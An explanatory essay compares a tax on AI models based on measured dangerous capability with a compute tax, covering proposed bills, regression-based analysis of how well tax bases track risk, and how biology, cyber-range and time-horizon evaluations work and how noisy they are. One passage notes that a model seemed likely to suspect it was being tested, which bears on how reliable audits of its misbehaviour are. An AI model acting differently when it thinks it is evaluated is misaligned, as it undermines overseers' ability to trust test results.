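# Taxing AI Models by Measured Dangerous Capability Instead of Training Compute

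## What a levy on dangerous capability is

A levy on dangerous capability, or capability levy, is a proposed tax on companies that develop advanced AI models. The amount would depend on the dangerous things a model can do in tests, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It is an alternative to a compute tax, which would charge the same companies by the amount of calculation used to train the model. No legislature appears to have enacted a capability levy, and the main AI tax bills before the US Congress in 2026 use other bases. A few scholars have made proposals that are closer to a capability levy.

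### External harm and corrective taxes

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who neither take part in the activity that causes it nor receive compensation. The British economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, wrote about factory smoke. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the factory burns more coal than it would if the owner bore the full cost. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the owner for that external cost. The owner can then cut the smoke or pay the tax, whichever is cheaper.

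Every tax has a base, the thing the government measures, and a rate, the amount it charges per unit of that thing. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne has tonnes of carbon dioxide as its base and $50 as its rate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, say the base of a corrective tax should be close to the harm, verifiable by the authorities, and something the company can still reduce, since a tax on something already fixed changes nobody's behaviour. The rate should roughly equal the marginal external cost, which is the extra harm that one more unit of the base does to others. Carbon dioxide is unusually well suited to such a tax because a tonne does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, whereas AI has no comparable unit.

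### Why compute is the usual base

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a standard language model there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes about 3×10^26 FLOP to train. The developer chooses both figures when planning the run, so it can calculate a compute tax before training ends, and usually before training starts.

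Outsiders can check the figure too, without having to judge what the model can do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing tokens, that the large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes into training models or running them. They rate a tax on FLOP "high" for auditability. The tax they rate falls on a model's use, but the counting is much the same. These conveniences help explain why a tax on computing power is one of the common proposals Korinek lists in *Future tax policy*, along with taxes on robots and tokens.

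Compute is harmless in itself and matters to a corrective tax only because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. Faivre and Cen call thresholds in compute or model size "brittle" and expect companies to restructure around them. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues more broadly that a tax on computing resources is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, such as total output. That objection is strongest against a tax meant to raise revenue or slow automation. A corrective tax is supposed to reduce an activity, so it should be judged by whether it reduces the harmful part.

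A capability levy taxes a model's dangerous capability directly instead of using training compute as a proxy, but capability is harder to measure than compute. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, described the general worry in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026): "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." He was talking about tokens and robots, which are much easier to count than the ability to help with a weapon.

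### From a hazard to a tax bill

The levy would run as a sequence of steps, and each needs someone to carry it out.

1. **Define the hazards.** A legislature, or a regulator acting on its instructions, lists the harmful tasks that count. "Cyber risk" is too loose to test. "Breaking into a defended company network without human help" is something a tester can set up.
2. **Test the model.** The assessor, the body whose finding fixes the tax, runs dangerous-capability evaluations: tests of how far a model can carry out a specified harmful task, or help a person to do so. Much depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's best performance.
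3. **Assign a score or a tier.** The assessor turns the test results into a number, or places the model in a capability tier, a band of assessed capability that carries one tax rate or one set of duties.
4. **Apply the rate.** The tax authority multiplies the score by a rate or looks up the charge for the tier. Tiers are simpler, but they create notches, points where a tiny difference in the result causes a jump in the tax.
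5. **Hear an appeal.** The developer can contest the finding. Under a compute tax a dispute would concern records and which training runs to include. Here the two sides would argue about whether the test was a fair one.
6. **Test again after a major update.** New tools or a modest amount of further training can change what a model can do without adding much to its compute.

The assessor cannot finish until there is a model to test, so the developer commits its training budget without knowing what tax will follow. At best, it could estimate the tax by running its own tests on early versions.

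### Three invented models

A small example makes the difference concrete. All of its figures are invented. The compute tax is $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The capability levy uses a hazard score, an imaginary scale of dangerous capability from 0 to 100, and charges $5 million for each point above 20:

compute tax = $1 × (training FLOP ÷ 10^18)

capability levy = $5 million × (hazard score − 20), or zero if the score is 20 or less

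Model A is a very large model with little dangerous ability. Models B and C took a sixth of the compute to train and are far more dangerous. B's developer keeps the model on its own servers, behind safeguards that block harmful requests. C's developer has published the model's weights, the file of trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it.

| Model | Training compute | Hazard score | Access | Compute tax | Capability levy |
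|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10^26 FLOP | 20 | not specified | $300m | $0 |
| B | 5×10^25 FLOP | 60 | hosted, with safeguards | $50m | $200m |
| C | 5×10^25 FLOP | 60 | downloadable weights | $50m | $200m |

Both taxes raise $400 million in total, but they differ in who pays, what they pay for, and how they can reduce their bill. If A's developer trained the same model with half the compute, it would save $150 million under the compute tax and nothing under the levy. If B's developer lowered its model's hazard score from 60 to 50, it would save $50 million under the levy, as much as its entire compute tax, and nothing under the compute tax.

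Neither schedule distinguishes B from C, although B's developer can block a dangerous request and C's developer cannot control a downloaded copy. The example also assumes that a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more, and that a test can show this. Supporters of the levy have to prove both.

### What a point of danger costs

The $5 million rate is also invented, and a real legislature would struggle to set a better one. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among AI's external costs. They mean severe misuse, such as a biological weapon that kills a large part of a population, or people losing control of AI systems. Developers gain from building frontier models, the most advanced ones, while the risk falls on everyone, including future generations. Faivre and Cen add that society bears some cost even if no catastrophe happens, through fear and precautions.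 But they regard capability, probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative" in this area, and rare events as hard to quantify in advance.

The levy combines quantities that are not equally measurable. A tester can watch a model break into a practice network, but no test of the model can settle how likely someone is to use it against a real network or how much damage would follow. The levy needs the first measurement for its base and the other two quantities for its rate. Suppose that one more hazard point raised the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 200,000. The expected harm would be $5 million, so a rate of $5 million per point would be right. If the true figure were 1 in 20,000, the rate should be $50 million, and it is hard to see what evidence a finance ministry could use to determine which figure was correct. The right rate would therefore remain uncertain even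 if the capability score were precise. A compute tax has the same problem with its rate, so this is no reason to prefer taxing compute.

For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess or windfall profits, meaning profits above some ordinary level, rather than capability. They concede that such taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin. An unprofitable company with a dangerous model would owe nothing. Their analysis of harm that is hard to reverse fits a capability levy better. They argue that the charge for such harm should fall upstream, near the point of production, and give the unrestricted availability of frontier models without guardrails as an example.

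### What governments and scholars have proposed

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October, gives the widest list of AI taxes. It covers taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, along with general tax reforms. None of the 34 entries has assessed capability or training FLOP as its stated base, though several, such as a cloud computing tax and a tariff on AI chips, would tax compute indirectly.

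Among the bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is the closest to a conventional excise. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it as H.R. 10044 on August 6, 2026, with two co-sponsors, and its official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". A company would be taxed on either the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever yields more tax, according to the sponsor's summary, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and increase as unemployment rises. At the starting rates, a company would therefore pay the token-based tax only if its tokens were worth more than one and a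 half times its AI revenue.

PRIA's policy-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes the taxpayers as firms that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. For models with downloadable weights, Casar's office says the tax falls on the company that deploys the model, and only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. On that description, the developer of model C would owe nothing for copies that other people run, however dangerous those copies were.

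Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, would impose a levy on company equity. A company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the company. Training compute helps determine which firms the bill covers. A firm can fall under it by running data centres, making chips or advanced robots, or offering "AI services", which the bill defines through models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training methods became more efficient, so the drafters evidently did not expect a fixed number of operations to keep its meaning. Models A, B and C are all above the threshold, and their different hazard scores would not change how the bill treats them.

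Other politicians have proposed levies on energy or tokens, or have left the basis undefined. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy that data centres consume. Bloomberg Government reports that Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax without stating a rate, and that Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund to which AI firms would make a "contribution" of unspecified form. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

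Most of these plans are about jobs, public revenue or the local burden of data centres. Tokens, income and electricity are sensible tax bases for those purposes, and a hazard score would be an odd one. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted a tax to do. Capability is nearly absent from the list, probably more because lawmakers had other purposes in mind than because they had judged the idea and rejected it.

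The closest thing to an assessed base is a proposal by a tax scholar. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes to treat an AI program as a legal person separate from the company that owns it, and to tax the program's income at a rate that depends on its scores on indices of harm. One index might count hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up, and another might measure how much copyrighted material went into training. The indices would be modeled on the environmental and social ratings that investors use for companies, and the government could revise them as the technology changed. In the law review version, *Boden Lecture*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) call for an "objective assessment" of harmfulness and would give the tax to the countries where the program's users are.

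This proposal has the assessor, the score and the schedule of a capability levy. But the harms it scores are everyday faults such as defamation and bias, and Avi-Yonah expressly leaves out future systems with general human-level intelligence. It also still taxes income, and the score affects only the rate. If C's developer gave the model away and earned nothing from it, the developer would owe no tax on it, even with a score of 60.

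Two other proposals use the tax system to reward safety but do not tax danger itself. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Yonathan Arbel and Mirit Eyal, proposes redirecting research credits towards safety work, offering credits to consumers who choose safe AI, and penalising companies that fail to comply. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that a firm may pass the test while barely changing the underlying risk. This warning applies at least as strongly to a tax based entirely on test results.

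*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging AI developers for catastrophic risk through an insurance fee. The government would cover developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Membership would be compulsory, and each developer's fee would depend on how risky a panel of experts, including the developers themselves, judged it to be. To encourage honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which panelists give their own view and predict what others will answer, and are rewarded if their view turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A capability levy would be based on the measured performance of a particular model rather than on informed opinion about its developer's risk.

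## Whether capability tracks risk better than training compute

A tax on an imperfect proxy for harm can still do much of the good of a tax on the harm itself. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show how to estimate how much. They regress the true harm of each product on the variable that the government taxes. The resulting R² is the share of the variation in harm that a straight-line prediction from the taxed variable accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Under certain conditions, it is also the share of a perfect tax's welfare gain that the imperfect tax captures, where the gain is measured relative to a uniform tax that charges every product the average harm.

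The reason is that the damage from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error. A tax that is $10 too high stops some purchases that were worth making. At $20 too high it stops twice as many, and the average loss on each is twice as large, so the total loss is four times as great. Regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, so the best tax on a proxy follows that line:

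share of the gain captured = 1 − (squared errors of the proxy tax ÷ squared errors of the uniform tax) = R²

The conditions are fairly demanding. Each product's harm per unit must stay the same whatever the tax. Demand and costs must be linear over the relevant range. The products that the tax overcharges or undercharges can't be the ones whose buyers react most to price, and close substitutes can't tend to have similar errors in their tax. The model is also limited to competitive markets with a single market failure and a fixed list of products.

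Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to cars and get two very different results. US fuel-economy rules kept using a laboratory test from 1978 after the Environmental Protection Agency introduced a better one in 2008. They treat the new ratings as the truth and the old ones as a noisy version, and find an R² above 0.97. Random mismeasurement therefore caused very little loss, although they warn that the loss could be substantial if regulators failed to correct the old test's average bias.

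The other result concerns how long cars last. Fuel-economy rules count the fuel a car burns per mile but not the miles it travels before it is scrapped, so two models with the same rating can have very different lifetime emissions. Here the R² was 0.29, and the rules recovered only about a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that also counted lifetime mileage.

Frontier AI does not fit the conditions well. There are few developers, a model has no obvious fixed harm per unit, and the theory assumes that products stay the same, while the main purpose of a capability levy is to make developers change them. R² is still a useful measure of how closely a tax base tracks risk, but it does not show whether risk rises or falls as the base grows. In the invented example of models A, B and C, compute predicts the hazard score perfectly, with an R² of 1, because the two smaller models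 have the same score. But the line slopes downwards, so a legislature using that prediction would have to charge small training runs more than large ones.

### How much test error the levy can bear

Dangerous capability is harder to measure than fuel use, partly because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Suppose that a measured score is the true capability plus a random error, and that the error has nothing to do with either capability or harm. The reliability of the score, λ, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models:

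λ = var(true capability) ÷ (var(true capability) + var(error))

The R² of harm on the score is their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances. Random error leaves the covariance alone and inflates the variance of the score, so:

R² with the measured score = R² with true capability × λ

Jacobsen and colleagues give a similar-looking correction for noise in the harm data, but that noise only makes a tax look worse than it is, whereas noise in the taxed score makes the tax itself worse.

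Suppose, using invented figures, that compute predicts harm with an R² of 0.2 and true capability predicts it with an R² of 0.6. Developers can count compute almost exactly, so its R² stays at 0.2. Measured capability has an R² of 0.48 if the test's reliability is 0.8, but only 0.15 if its reliability is 0.25. It predicts harm better than compute only if reliability exceeds one third. If true hazard scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, measured capability would remain the better tax base until the standard deviation of the test error reached about 28 points.

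That looks generous, but it depends entirely on the 0.2 and the 0.6. Nobody appears to have run a regression of this kind for AI harm, and it is hard to see where the data would come from, since the catastrophes the levy is meant to price have not happened.

The comparison can be made without data on harm if compute affects harm only by producing capability, so that compute gives no further information about harm once someone knows a model's true capability. The R² of harm on compute then equals the R² of harm on capability multiplied by the R² of capability on compute. For the capability levy, the R² of harm on measured capability is the same first factor multiplied by λ, the test's reliability. The capability levy is therefore better aimed whenever λ exceeds the R² of capability on compute. In the invented case, that threshold is again 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. Researchers can study both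 λ and the R² of capability on compute without waiting for a disaster.

### What compute still predicts

No common scale of dangerous capability exists, so most of the evidence concerns general ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how the AI company Anthropic uses the index, describes the method as item response theory, a technique familiar from school examinations. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, on one scale. In the usual version, the chance that a model solves a task is:

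chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model need not take every benchmark to get a score, which helps when old tests become too easy and testers replace them.

Much of the recent progress on this scale came from things other than larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, put many of them far below that figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Under the hypothetical compute tax, the bill for each model trained with under 10^26 FLOP would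 be less than $100 million, compared with $300 million for the harmless model A.

机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10^26 figure to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has campaigned since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Kaplan also gives a ceiling rather than a figure for each model, so outsiders can't calculate an R² from it.

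Better methods explain part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and data collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same performance took about 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019, and a tax at a fixed rate per FLOP on a model with that performance would have fallen by the same factor.

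Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Small experiments therefore understate how much these innovations help at the frontier.

A legislature could deal with the average drift by raising the rate per FLOP every year, much as Senator Sanders's bill would have the Treasury adjust its threshold. But a higher rate would not account for differences between developers that use the same compute in the same year and get very different models. Compute also remains scarce. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage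 of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A tax on a company's total computing would cover more of these uses than a tax on the final training run.

The reliability of the capability score, λ, depends on which models the levy covers. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, scores run from about 80 for weak early models to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in December 2025. An error of a few points matters little across that range, but it matters more among frontier models, which often score close together. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, 151.5 to 158.4, overlaps with GPT-5.2's, 149.0 to 157.0. Because the levy would fall on frontier developers, the same test could have a high λ across the history of AI and a low one among the taxed models. Compute would also lose predictive power in such a narrow group, so it remains unclear which measure would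 track risk better there.

### Perplexity as a middle course

If compute is too remote from capability and tests are too noisy, a legislature might look for something in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next:

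perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if eight tokens were equally likely. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training.

Pachocki suggested using perplexity to set limits rather than taxes. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. But the measure's advantages would also apply to a tax. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could therefore learn its tax partway through training, sooner than under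 a capability levy but later than under a compute tax.

OpenAI's own record shows how loosely perplexity and ability are connected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on it, although almost three years separate them. Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, so a tax on perplexity would have missed it. (Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens.)

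The pattern changed in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ECI shows no comparable acceleration, so a tax rate based on the 2025 relationship between the two measures would have been badly wrong in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's researchers have since offered the hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as when they reason at length before answering.

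Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but objects to it as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models, which 机器之心 reports with scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

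*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, although their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so a perplexity tax would charge it the most, even though it scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

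Kaplan also argues that perplexity is too easy to make worse on purpose. A developer could alter the last phase of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and report a higher loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so the developer would give up almost no revenue. To lower an ECI score, by contrast, the developer must either sell a worse model or lie about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors could catch crude versions by reading the training code and data. That is much more work than checking a cloud company's record of FLOP, so perplexity loses much of the appeal of a simple proxy.

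Kaplan's remaining objection is that if pretraining were restricted, developers would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and the resulting models might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect that it was being tested. A perplexity tax would encourage the same switch because it would not cover reinforcement learning.

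These objections matter less for a limit that works alongside other limits, and Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal on those terms. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining and is difficult to compare across laboratories. The objections are more serious for a tax, because the tax base alone determines what a developer owes.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%) would have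 continued even if perplexity had not changed.

The same regression gives some support for using perplexity. Its R² was 0.90, and a tax can account for release dates by changing the rate each year. If the government wanted to tax general ability, a capability test would need a reliability of about 0.9 to do better among these models. But the sample is small, none of the developers had a reason to inflate their perplexity, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Perplexity ranks GPT-4.5 and o3, two closed models released within two months of each other, in the wrong order.

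### From general ability to hazard, and from hazard to harm

The ECI avoids most of these problems because it scores the finished model. On Anthropic's version, Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scores 179.4, and an internal model from November 2026 scores 186.3. But a levy based on the ECI would tax general benchmark performance. A model that is better at proving theorems or repairing software scores higher, whether or not those abilities help anyone do harm.

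Hazard tests measure something narrower than general ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Two models with the same ECI could score very differently on hazard tests if one developer had removed the relevant biology from its training data or trained its model intensively to break into networks. ECI and hazard results probably move together in most cases, since skill at writing software helps a model attack it. But the levy is also meant to cover the exceptions, where general ability is least informative about hazard.

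A good hazard test still falls short of expected harm, which depends on what happens outside the laboratory:

expected harm = number of attempts × rise in the success rate × damage per success

Suppose access to a model raises the novices' success rate from 5% to 15%. If ten groups a year attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model adds one successful attack a year on average, but if one group tries every hundred years, it adds one every thousand years. The test result is the same in both cases, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 1,000. The number of attempts that get help depends on safeguards and on who can obtain the model, which is why B and C have equal hazard scores but unequal risks. The rise in the success rate also depends on what else is available, because a model adds little if a free one already gives the same help.

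A hazard score leaves out the number of attempts, much as a fuel-economy rating gives a car's harm per mile but leaves out its lifetime mileage. The R² of 0.29 suggests how large the loss from such an omission can be, even when the rating is accurate. Better tests would raise λ but would not recover any of that loss.

Training compute, like a hazard score, doesn't measure how widely people use a model. This favours neither tax base unless compute is correlated with use, and the correlation could run in either direction. The companies with the most users may also do the largest training runs, in which case compute carries some information about exposure that a hazard score lacks. Or models that need less compute may be cheaper to copy and run, and so reach more people whom no developer can supervise. A compute tax would then charge least for the models with the greatest exposure.

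## How dangerous capabilities are measured and how far off the results can be

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with an AI model and what currently stops them. The testers choose tasks that represent the difficult part of doing that harm and measure how well people do on them without the model. They then elicit the model's best performance, score it, and compare the score with a threshold. An error at an early stage affects the final result, however carefully the testers do the rest.

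### Biology and the help a novice gets

In biology, the usual worry is that a model will help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Testing a model with exam questions is cheap but measures only what it knows, so researchers also measure its uplift, or how much it helps, by comparing how novices perform with and without it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked at computers on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had results on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. If the threshold were "a novice with the model does at least as well as an expert", the models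 would have crossed it on those three sets.

In the trial, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more practised user might gain more than the trial measured. A regulator would have to decide whether to base the levy on what typical novices achieve with a model or on what more skilled users could achieve.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a test that is closer to growing a virus than solving problems at a computer is. In a randomised trial at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, researchers gave novices either language models or the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a copy of its genetic sequence. The trial took eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers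 had released newer models than the mid-2025 ones it covered, so a levy that relied on trials like this would often be based on results for the previous year's models.

### Cyber attacks on practice networks

Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks by having it attack a practice network and recording how far it gets. *How good is Mythos?* reviews the test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI runs narrow tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and broader tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must break into step by step.

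One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 10 hours or more. Each model had ten attempts. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps three times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished them twice. No earlier model had finished them all.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With two, it runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need about 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

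The results also depend on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview made a large advance from zero in completed attacks, but its advance looks modest in steps completed, because Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. A 30% success rate may also understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

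Testers also have to choose a budget, since models get further when they can use more tokens. The two models are roughly tied at equal token budgets. But GPT-5.5's tokens cost a quarter to a fifth as much, so it might well do better if the budgets were equal in money instead. A money budget is also closer to the limit a real attacker faces.

The ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack some common security tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but it won't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. No model had succeeded on a harder range, Cooling Tower, so a levy that counted completed attacks would score every model zero there.

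### Automated AI research and time horizons

AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development faster than people can supervise it. METR's best-known measure of progress toward this is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for four hours.

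Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. The test has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. The AI model then makes its own attempts, typically eight per task, and a program marks each one as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

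chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

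*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is estimated to complete half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If a legal threshold lay within that interval, the test could not show which side of it the model was on.

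### What more runs can fix

The error in an average test score has several parts. With K tasks and n runs of each task:

expected squared error ≈ (variance between tasks ÷ K) + (variance between runs ÷ (K × n)) + bias²

Running the model more often raises n, which shrinks only the middle term. The testers have to write more tasks to shrink the first term. Adding runs or tasks of the same kind does not remove bias, meaning any error that pushes all the results the same way.

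In METR's data, repeating a task adds little information, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every run of a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%.

The choice of tasks causes much more uncertainty, and METR's March note treats it as the main source. Long tasks are especially scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon noticeably. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the note's explanation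 is that a few tasks can matter this much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's two public data releases share 155 tasks, out of 170 in one and 228 in the other, so they are also a weak check on each other.

Errors in estimating how long tasks take people are a separate problem, and running the model again does not correct them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included this uncertainty when calculating the horizons, and the confidence intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors in different tasks partly cancel. Systematic errors do not cancel, so if METR's engineers were all unusually fast, for example, every task would look shorter than it is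 and every horizon would be too low.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so counting failed attempts raises the horizons. The March note describes an error in the other direction. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models.

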